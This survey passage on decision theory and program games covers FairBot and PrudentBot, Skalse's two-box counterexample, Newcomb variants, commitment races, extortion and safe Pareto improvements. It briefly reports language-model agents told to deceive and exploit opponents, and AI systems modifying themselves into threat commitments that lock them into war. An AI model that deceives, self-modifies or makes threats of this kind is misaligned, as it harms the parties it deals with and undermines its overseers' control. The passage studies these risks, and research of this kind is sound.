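Some opponents, such as large neural networks, may be too complicated to prove anything about. A program can instead run the opponent's program and copy its move, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the loop with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move.

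When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. The others then copy that move, so both players cooperate. On average this takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99 if ε is 1%. Filan considers this wasteful. Oesterheld agrees but suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

The program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it averages 2 − 2ε, just below its security level, while DefectBot averages 2 + 3ε. If ε is 1%, these averages are 1.98 and 2.03. The program resembles tit-for-tat and shares this weakness. A larger ε also makes defecting more attractive. An opponent gains 2 by defecting but loses 3(1 − ε) on average because the program copies the move, so cooperating is the better choice only if ε is below 1/3.

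The program also cooperates with some programs that rely on proof. Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove about an opponent that either cooperates outright or copies the other program's move.

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average, and the number can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to. They also prove that simulation without shared randomness cannot sustain everything that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can, but exactly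 what it can sustain is an open question.

### Whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, while PrudentBot gets 5 and leaves CooperateBot with 0. The game theorist Ken Binmore would probably have approved of PrudentBot exploiting CooperateBot. He wrote in 1987 that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents", though he also considered it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all. The philosopher Peter Danielson, in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, favoured players who cooperate only when they must to secure the other player's cooperation. Like PrudentBot, they defect against unconditional cooperators.

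Barasz and colleagues argue that we feel reluctant to defect against CooperateBot because we imagine it as a person. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make the patient ill enough to need a hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, though it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by infecting friends. They accept that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if the patient cared about the virus's welfare.

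Oesterheld raises a different concern, that an apparent CooperateBot may be a test. Suppose an author picks a program at random from a list. The first program is CooperateBot, and each of the others cooperates with an opponent only if that opponent cooperates with the program before it. Defecting against one program on the list gains 2 if the author picked that program, but loses 3 if the author picked the next one. Defecting against CooperateBot is therefore a mistake if the second program is more than two thirds as likely to have been picked as CooperateBot.

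Filan replies that most things an agent encounters, such as a water bottle, are not agents, and that treating them all as possible tests would lead to bad decisions. Filan would prefer a program to check whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Oesterheld agrees that this would be desirable but thinks it is hard to achieve. An agent has to judge how likely it is that somebody is simulating her choice.

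Third parties can also change whether exploitation pays. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament between nine strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one player decided whether to split an endowment of 60 equally or keep all of it, after seeing the other's strategy. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the first strategy implied. Two of the strategies took opposite views of unconditional cooperators:

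- "Cooperation coalition" took everything from them, on the grounds that they subsidise defectors.
- "Chivalry" treated each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator.

Chivalry therefore took everything from Cooperation coalition, which did the same in return. Utility in this tournament was logarithmic, so a player gained only about 0.68 by keeping the whole endowment instead of half, but lost about 3.43 when another player refused to share with her. Exploiting unconditional cooperators raised a player's total utility only if there were more than about five of them for each player who punished her for it. A strategy that treated others as they would treat it finished first, just ahead of Cooperation coalition, and Chivalry came third. Unconditional defection came last, and unconditional cooperation second to last. The ranking depends on the pool, which contained one player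 of each kind.

### Strategies written by language models

Human programmers have struggled to make good use of an opponent's code. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes an early tournament, probably the same one, in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. A program could contain those words and still defect.

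In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

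The researchers then had one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. They gave its agents one of three instructions:

- maximise your payoff
- maximise your payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- maximise your payoff, and use deception where it helps

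Each experiment had ten runs of ten stages each. In each stage, both agents wrote a Python program that played ten rounds of the game. From the second stage on, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and see the results so far before writing. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much higher than them. The cooperative agents scored lower against the other two types than against their own, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. The cooperative agents mostly defended themselves by writing programs that addressed weaknesses the opponent had tried to exploit.

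The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results give little evidence about whether code-reading itself protects cooperators. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of earlier moves. A single-round game has no such record, so a program that does not read its opponent's code has no information about that opponent.

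## Why no theory does best against every rival

A program that can read its opponent's code can reward or punish any feature of that code. For any program X, somebody could write a rival that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 2 against this rival, while any other program that defects gets 5, even one that differs from X only by an extra space. Barasz and colleagues use this example to show that for every program, there is some opponent against which another program would earn more.

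### Rivals that respond only to behaviour

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means their moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour, so an extra space in an opponent's source code makes no difference to them. But Barasz and colleagues give three examples of obstacles to defining a best program, even when every opponent is a modal agent.

TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot would not, so TrollBot defects against both, and each gets 2. A program that cooperated with DefectBot and defected against everyone else would get 5 from TrollBot, but 0 from DefectBot. No program can get more than 2 from TrollBot unless it gets the sucker's payoff from DefectBot, so a program that never gets the sucker's payoff cannot also do best against TrollBot.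 More generally, if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, then for each of the two there is a modal agent that cooperates with it and defects against the other.

JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, and modal agents treat the two alike. But against a rival that isn't a modal agent and cooperates only with FairBot, FairBot gets 3 and JustBot gets 0. A program could therefore do as well as FairBot against every modal agent and still be exploitable.

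WaitFairBot has a version for each whole number K, which cooperates if the system PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent will cooperate. PA+K is Peano Arithmetic strengthened K times, each time by assuming that the previous system is consistent. Since PA+K cannot prove its own consistency, only a stronger system can prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone, so an opponent that relies on a weaker system cannot tell WaitFairBot from DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues state, with only a proof sketch, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. CooperateBot scores 3 against every version of WaitFairBot, but only because it would also cooperate with DefectBot.

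Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may still be good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these, like DefectBot, ignore what their opponents will do, and others, like FairBot, respond to it sensibly. Nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They leave open whether anyone can turn this idea into a useful formal definition of the best program.

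### Two boxes for any theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) extends the argument from programs to all decision theories. For any theory X, imagine an agent who faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out beforehand what X recommends in this situation, then left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it and put $2,000 in it otherwise. The agent knows this rule.

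| What X permits | Opaque box holds | Followers of X get | A different theory can recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the transparent box** | $2,000 | $1,000 | the opaque box, for $2,000 |
| **Only the opaque box** | nothing | nothing | the transparent box, for $1,000 |
| **Either box** | nothing | $1,000 or nothing | the transparent box, for $1,000 |

In each case, the followers of some other theory do at least as well as X's followers, and sometimes better. If X permits either box, a follower who takes the transparent one does as well as anyone, but following X does not ensure that she takes it. Letting her randomise does not help, because the opaque box is still empty. If she takes it with probability p, she averages $1,000(1 − p).

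Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one option. This excludes some versions of CDT. They require an option to still look best after the agent has decided on it, and in some problems no option meets this requirement.

Adding an exception to X for this problem does not help, because the amended theory is a new theory, and another pair of boxes can be set up for it. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the rule for filling the opaque box can depend on them too.

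Each theory fails in a different problem. When the boxes' contents depend on what FDT chooses, an FDT agent reasons that if her procedure chose the opaque box, that box would be empty, so she takes the transparent one for $1,000. A CDT agent who works this out can take the opaque box and get $2,000, but another pair of boxes depends on CDT in the same way.

### Whether the problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every setting. Even "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet, does well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. They hope for a theory that does at least as well as every rival in fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

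They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to whether the agent will take one box, not to her reasons. A problem would be unfair if it paid her for following EDT, or for what she would do in some other problem. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

By this definition, the program that defects only against X creates an unfair problem, because it responds to its opponent's code. So does TrollBot, because it responds to how its opponent would treat DefectBot. But Skalse's problem seems fair. The boxes contain the same amounts for everyone, and an agent's payoff depends only on which box she takes. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what X recommends, but not which theory the agent follows.

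Greene similarly requires that the rule for rewarding an agent not essentially refer to the theory she uses. Skalse's rule refers to X whichever theory the agent uses, so the problem appears to meet this condition too.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game very similar to Skalse's, which punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories might win. They consider this intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of himself. But they do not know whether every problem that is unfair to one theory has a counterpart that is unfair to another, or how to construct such counterparts in general. Skalse's problem therefore meets their definition of fairness but probably not their intuitive standard.

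Tightening the definition to exclude such cases would also exclude some ordinary games. Suppose two shopkeepers each choose one of two towns, and make a profit only if they choose different ones. If one is Fiona, the other has to act differently from her. A shopkeeper with another theory who can predict Fiona's choice picks the other town. Fiona's exact copy cannot do this, so unless she and her copy can randomise, both end up in the same town and make no profit. Few people would call this game unfair. The idea of a fair problem is easier to apply to a lone agent facing a predictor than to games between agents who each use a particular theory.

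### Different beliefs about the same boxes

One could also reply to Skalse that followers of different theories face different problems, because their beliefs differ even though they see the same boxes and have the same options. If an agent knows that she follows X, her taking the opaque box is evidence that X permits it, and therefore that the box is empty, whereas a follower of another theory gets no evidence about X by taking it.

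An argument in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) helps show why their beliefs must differ. Lewis imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor leaves $1,000,000 only if he expects the agent to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. The agent is convinced that the predictor predicts well.

- If EDT considers taking one box irrational, she expects to find the million if she takes one box, so EDT recommends taking one box.
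- If EDT considers taking both irrational, she expects to find the million if she takes both, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT is indifferent, she expects no million either way, so taking both is better by $1,000 and EDT is not indifferent.

Each case leads to a contradiction, so the problem is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to an EDT agent when Skalse's boxes depend on EDT. If she were certain that EDT forbids taking the opaque box, she would be certain it held $2,000, and EDT would recommend taking it. If she were certain that EDT permits taking it, she would be certain it was empty, and EDT would recommend leaving it. So she cannot be certain whether EDT permits taking it while she is choosing, although a follower of another theory can be. If she is confident that she will do whatever EDT recommends, she treats taking the opaque box as a sign that it is empty, and takes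 the transparent one.

An FDT agent has no such difficulty when the boxes' contents depend on FDT. She could even look inside the opaque box, see $2,000 and still leave it, because she supposes the box would have been empty if her procedure had chosen it.

Skalse considers the reply about differing beliefs plausible but notes that it would also rule out some familiar comparisons. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can each predict their own choice in Newcomb's problem, and therefore what the opaque box probably contains. Their beliefs differ, so EDT's greater winnings would no longer count against CDT. The reply also doesn't help someone choosing a theory in the meta-game, because she wants to know how much its users will earn, whether or not their different beliefs mean that they face different problems.

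A defender of X could instead say that X gives the right advice even though its followers earn less. If X recommends the transparent box, they get $1,000, and they would have got nothing if it had recommended the other box. Sometimes the rational choice earns less, as when someone declines a lottery ticket that turns out to win. But in Skalse's problem, unlike in the lottery, the agent has information that logically determines what is in the box.

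If X's followers are right to take $1,000, the followers of another theory are presumably not wrong to take $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent follows. Skalse does not see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Skalse's problem also bears on an old argument against CDT. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem sometimes taunt those who take both by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, who favoured taking both, replied that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He conceded that one-boxers could consistently reject this reply. By their standard of rationality, as the impossible problem above shows, nobody can reserve riches for an irrational choice unless the reward comes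 as a surprise to the agent. Lewis considered the dispute a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the taunt does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that wealth is a sign of rationality only when agents have had equal opportunities. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing in it for anyone else. A blue-eyed agent who foolishly leaves the transparent box behind ends up richer than a green-eyed agent who takes both. Wells thinks agents also have unequal opportunities in Newcomb's problem, because EDT agents usually find the opaque box full and CDT agents usually find it empty.

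Wells then describes a problem in which agents have equal opportunities and EDT agents end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gains her nothing. She can also look at a light, which depends partly on the contents and partly on a prediction of whether she will pay for the box. An EDT agent who sees the light will pay whether it is on or off, because she treats paying as evidence that the box contains the cheque. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT by distinguishing four problems that Wells's example could describe, and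 argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each.

In Skalse's problem, everyone finds the same amounts in the boxes. If greater wealth always showed greater rationality under such conditions, every theory would give irrational advice in its own version of the problem. A better explanation, at least for EDT, is that the other agents can be certain of something the EDT agent cannot. We can then judge agents' rationality by their wealth only if they have an equal opportunity both to know where the money is and to take it. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow loosens the link between wealth and rationality in another way, by imagining a two-boxer who concludes that rationality shows in how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than how much she has.

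Greene applies the taunt to both CDT and EDT. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, agents who follow either theory take both and usually leave with $1,000. An agent who would take only one box, even after seeing that both were full, usually leaves with $1,000,000. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its aim is to make its users successful, whatever account of expected utility it relies on.

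Greene compares choosing a decision theory to running an experiment. In Newcomb's problem, if the experimenter varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. If she varies the agent's theory and lets the prediction change with it, theories that recommend taking one box do better. For a fair comparison, the agents should have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate.

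Greene finds problems with three earlier theories of this kind:

- David Gauthier's agent follows plans that would have maximised expected utility at an earlier time, but the theory does not specify which time.
- Edward McClennen's agent keeps to plans she has actually resolved to follow, so she takes both boxes if she learns of the prediction only after it has been made.
- Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have bound herself to, given the beliefs she would have without any evidence. On a causal reading, if those beliefs make it very unlikely that the prediction is still to come, she takes both boxes.

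Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, and so judges a theory by its success in the experiments under study.

### Which rivals a theory has to beat

These arguments rule out a theory that does best against every rival, but they do not rule out an unexploitable one. Let V(X, R) be the payoff to a user of theory X against a rival R in some game. To do best against every rival, X would have to satisfy

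V(X, R) ≥ V(Z, R) for every theory Z and every rival R

To be unexploitable in the sense of never falling below the security level s, it only has to satisfy

V(X, R) ≥ s for every rival R

The best reply can differ from one rival to the next, while s stays the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X can still get 2 by defecting against the program that singles it out. FairBot and PrudentBot get at least 2 against every opponent, including TrollBot and WaitFairBot. In Skalse's problem, an agent can guarantee $1,000 by taking the transparent box. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, rewarding people for using some other theory is not a general way to make an agent lose money when she could have walked away.

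Anyone who claims that a theory is the best therefore has to specify which rivals it will meet, or how likely it is to meet each one. Suppose a share t of opponents are TrollBots and the rest are DefectBots. PrudentBot gets 2 against either. A program that cooperates only with DefectBot gets 5 against TrollBot and 0 against DefectBot. Its average is 5t, which beats PrudentBot's 2 if more than 40% of opponents are TrollBots. When Barasz and colleagues say that TrollBots should not be expected to arise naturally, they are in effect assuming that t is small. Someone who doesn't know t can still choose PrudentBot for its guarantee of 2.

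## Rivals who commit first or make threats

Hardly anyone would gain by building a TrollBot. But a rival can gain by binding itself to a move in advance if its opponent always makes the best reply to whatever she learns. The usual example is Chicken, here with a payoff of 5 instead of 4 for being the only one to drive straight:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
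| **Row goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row thinks that Column will go straight with probability q, swerving is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q to her, and going straight is worth 5(1 − q). She does better to go straight if q is below 2/3 and to swerve if it is above. Once she knows that Column will go straight, she swerves and gets 1, while Column gets 5. CDT and EDT agents both swerve when they know this, so a rival who understands them has a reason to commit to going straight and make sure they find out.

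Whether this is exploitation depends on the definition. Row still gets her security level of 1. But she ends up 4 behind her rival, and if (3, 3) is the fair outcome, she gets less than her fair payoff while the rival gets more. An agent can therefore pass the security-level test and still be the kind of opponent a bully would look for. This weakness doesn't appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is always the best reply there and a rival gains nothing by committing first.

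### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes encounters between agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, even if someone arranged those options maliciously. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

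Which agent commits first depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. Suppose one driver predicts on Monday that the other will go straight, and so decides to swerve. The other driver decides to go straight on Tuesday, without having thought about her rival, but she still committed first. Predicting what a rival will do is a way of learning about it, so an agent can have a reason to commit before thinking much.

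Let c be the probability that the rival has committed to going straight. Suppose two agents who both wait get 3 each on average, either because they both swerve or because they toss a coin to decide who does. Committing is then worth 5(1 − c), and waiting is worth 3 − 2c. These are the same expressions as before, with c in place of q, so choosing whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken, played earlier, when the players know less. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other has committed, committing looks worth 2.5 and waiting 2, so both commit and get 0.

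In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullying heavily, but they differ slightly on which demands count as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war. In a simpler case from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done.

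Each agent could demand 60% unless the other turns out to have made an incompatible commitment, but DiGiovanni argues that an agent may expect rivals who see this exception to take advantage of it by demanding more. In Chicken, the corresponding plan is to go straight unless the rival has committed to going straight, which is what the best-replier does.

One objection is that any intelligent agent would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo agrees that agents have a reason to think for longer, but while an agent thinks, others may be learning about it, which pushes it to commit sooner than is wise. Such fights are fairly rare among humans, but humans are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI may only have to change its code. For example, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately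 she could not commit to it.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but attempts to dismiss them have had mixed success. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist a rival's influence by making her own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and in April 2025 claimed only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

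### When both players use UDT

A UDT agent seems well placed to win such a race, since she follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. She can go straight against a best-replier who knows her policy and get a payoff of 5. She can also have a policy of crashing into bullies, which deters a best-replier who knows about it.

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that this advantage disappears when both players use UDT. Each wants to choose a policy that the other will have to respond to, and each must choose without first seeing what the other does. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An agent can adopt a policy of waiting to see what the rival does, but she has to decide whether to wait before she has any information about the rival. She also has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing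 a single move, and the race gives her less time to do it.

Players who use other theories also have to guess what their rivals will do, but they can draw on experience. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn by playing the game repeatedly, in reality or in their imagination. Demski suggests that even FairBot's proofs resemble this kind of learning. The standard way of calculating its moves looks like a repeated game in which FairBot cooperates until its opponent defects, then never cooperates again. But repetition also creates many new equilibria, some of them very bad for both players.

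A UDT agent can coordinate with the versions of herself she might have been, because they all share the beliefs she started with. But two separate agents who set aside everything they have learned have no reason to share any beliefs. Demski still favours ignoring observations of ordinary facts, like the result of a coin toss, when choosing a policy. Ignoring facts that an agent discovers by thinking, such as what a given program will do, no longer seems to make sense, though.

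Agents face a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent who responds to everything she learns can avoid a crash, but her rivals can influence her through what she learns. Fixing her policy early makes her harder to influence, but she then depends on what she believed at the time. She can still use new information by reacting to it as her earlier self would have wanted, but this doesn't make her earlier beliefs accurate. For example, if two UDT agents each start out thinking that the other is as likely to be a best-replier as a committed driver, both may go straight and get 0, which is below their security level.

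She also cannot avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. A rival can influence that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it does not, she has fixed her policy in advance.

A comment on Demski's essay proposes that UDT should swerve for a driver who has always been mad, but crash into one who went mad deliberately to make UDT swerve. A driver who foresees the crash then has no reason to go mad. The commenter's program for Chicken swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another reader imagines a human playing against this program, which has enough computing power to simulate the human in its proofs. The human goes straight, so the program can't prove that the human will swerve, and it swerves. The commenter agrees that the human wins, but says this is only because the human assumes that the program's proof system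 is consistent, and so can predict the program better than it can predict itself. The commenter asks for a strategy that beats the program without this assumption.

### What it costs to refuse a threat

FDT and UDT agents can refuse to pay even after a threat has been carried out, if a policy of refusing looked best beforehand. MacAskill uses a case called Bomb to argue against this kind of reasoning. An agent must take either the Left box, which is free, or the Right box, which costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right. She finds a note in which the predictor says that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. FDT still recommends Left, because agents with that policy save $100 and almost never find a bomb there.

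This advice looks less strange if the predictor is an extortionist. Suppose a criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand $10,000 to restore them. If the company refuses, it loses $200,000, but the criminal has wasted his effort and risked attracting the police. So he predicts how the company will respond and attacks only if he expects it to pay. Paying is like taking Right, refusing is like taking Left, and attacking is like planting the bomb. The criminal has a good reason to spare companies that would refuse, though, while the predictor in Bomb has no stated motive for sparing people who would take Left.

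Let a be the probability that he attacks a company whose policy is to pay, and b the probability that he attacks one whose policy is to refuse. Paying costs $10,000a on average and refusing costs $200,000b, so refusing is the cheaper policy if b is less than a twentieth of a. The table shows the average costs for a company that one criminal considers attacking:

| The criminal | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
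|---|---|---|
| **Predicts correctly 99% of the time** | $9,900 | $2,000 |
| **Predicts correctly 90% of the time** | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| **Attacks everyone** | $10,000 | $200,000 |

After a ransomware attack, a company that reasons by CDT or EDT pays, because paying restores its files. An FDT or UDT company refuses if a policy of refusing looked cheaper before the attack. In XOR blackmail, the CDT agent also refuses, but because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

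Suppose the criminal predicts correctly 99% of the time, but mistakenly attacks a company that refuses to pay. By refusing, the company loses $190,000 more than it would have lost by paying. Critics of FDT consider this act irrational, while its defenders judge the policy of refusing, which costs $7,900 less on average than a policy of paying. Game theorists have long argued over whether it is rational to carry out a plan once doing so no longer pays, and Bomb raises the same question. Someone choosing a theory in the meta-game does not have to settle it, because she chooses before any attack and wants the cheaper policy, but she does need to know what kind of criminal she will face.

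A refusal deters a criminal only if he foresees it and would lose something by attacking anyway. If being refused costs him k, and he thinks the company will pay with probability p, he expects to profit when $10,000p is more than k(1 − p). If k is close to zero, perhaps because his software attacks thousands of companies at once, he may as well attack everyone. A criminal who committed to an attack before learning the company's policy is not deterred either. Committing may have been a good bet if he expected most companies to pay.

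If exploitation requires a gain, the criminal does not exploit a company that always refuses, because he gains nothing from it. But the company can fall far below its security level, since it could have limited its loss to $10,000 by paying. A driver in Chicken also falls below their security level by going straight against someone already committed to doing so. Best-repliers never fall below their security level in these games, but they make it profitable to threaten them. An agent between these extremes can give in just rarely enough to make the threat unprofitable.

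### Giving rivals something harmless to threaten

Another approach is to limit the damage from threats that a rival carries out, without making the agent more or less likely to give in. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in 2017. The agent adopts a new goal that would otherwise be pointless, such as never being squirted with a water pistol, and takes threats against it as seriously as threats against her original goals. A rival can then threaten her with a water pistol. If the two misjudge each other and the rival carries out the threat, she gets wet, but her original goals are unharmed.

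A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that the agent will take threats against it seriously. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers an AI agent that cares equally about the original goal and the surrogate. If a rival ignores the surrogate, the agent responds to ordinary threats as it did before. DiGiovanni gives the surrogate slightly more weight, so that the rival has a reason to switch. The agent gives in to a surrogate threat as often as it would to an ordinary threat that was slightly worse for the rival to carry out. The rival can then win the same concessions with a threat that is slightly less bad for it to carry out.

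Unlike a policy of refusal, a surrogate goal does not harm the rival, but it also does not make the agent less exploitable, because she gives in as often as before.

### Improvements that leave the winner open

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised this idea in 2022 to what they called a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how players bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the war's damage without having to agree on a fair division.

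Ordinary agreements are harder to reach because the players may disagree about what would happen without one. In Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each player an average payoff of 3. But a driver who plans to go straight and is more than 60% confident that the other will swerve expects more than 3, and so will reject the coin toss. If both drivers are this confident, they both reject the toss, go straight and crash.

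Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how the players can improve the game without agreeing on who would win it. In their version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash, and Column has an extra option called Concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better. But the players can agree to share the 8. They bind themselves to play first with tokens marked "straight" and "swerve", and then to act on the result:

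| Tokens (Row, Column) | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve, swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes and Row pays 4 |
| **Straight, swerve** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes and Row pays 3 |
| **Swerve, straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes and Row pays 5 |
| **Straight, straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |

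The new rules move every payoff halfway to 5, so they don't change which choices are best. In both games, going straight is better than swerving if the chance that the other player goes straight is below 1/6. A player who expects to win therefore has no reason to object. The argument depends on players never choosing an option when another is better whatever the others do, and on their playing two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if a milder crash made the players bolder even though their incentives had the same structure.

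The method works only if there is some unused gain, like the 8 from conceding. In this section's original matrix, the payoffs in (3, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 5) each add up to 6, the most the players can get between them, so no change can make both players better off in any of those three outcomes. A rule that only rescales and shifts each player's payoffs, and leaves 1, 3 and 5 unchanged, must also leave the crash payoff at 0. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find such improvements considerably more often by letting players pay each other than earlier methods did.

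### When players would agree to an improvement

DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that can replace the crash without changing the other outcomes. Each program has a default strategy and a list of replacements for bad outcomes. Two such programs first compute the outcome their defaults would produce together. If both lists give the same replacement for that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

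In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot gives their principals 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants disagree, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. With suitable programs, they would then fall back on the third slot.

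Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well, by her own estimate, if she is willing to accept a fallback that gives each player the lowest payoff that player could get in any Pareto optimal outcome. In this section's Chicken matrix, that payoff is 1, which a driver gets by swerving when her rival goes straight. The players could average 1 each by, for example, crashing two thirds of the time and both swerving the rest.

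A fallback cannot hurt players who keep to their original strategies, but expecting one may make them more aggressive, which can leave them worse off. Suppose a crash is worth 1 instead of 0, and the other player goes straight with probability q. Going straight is then worth 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q, which is more than swerving's 3 − 2q unless the other player is certain to go straight. Both may then go straight and get 1 each. Without the fallback, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight with probability 2/3 and gets about 1.67 on average.

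DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and suggests two conditions that a player might want a rival to meet:

- Participation independence: the rival makes the same demands whether or not the player accepts the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: the rival makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the player would not accept the improvement.

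The drivers who both go straight can meet participation independence, because they choose at the same time and so cannot react to each other. But they fail foreknowledge independence, because each would have been more careful without the prospect of a fallback. Which of the two conditions players should insist on is still an open question.

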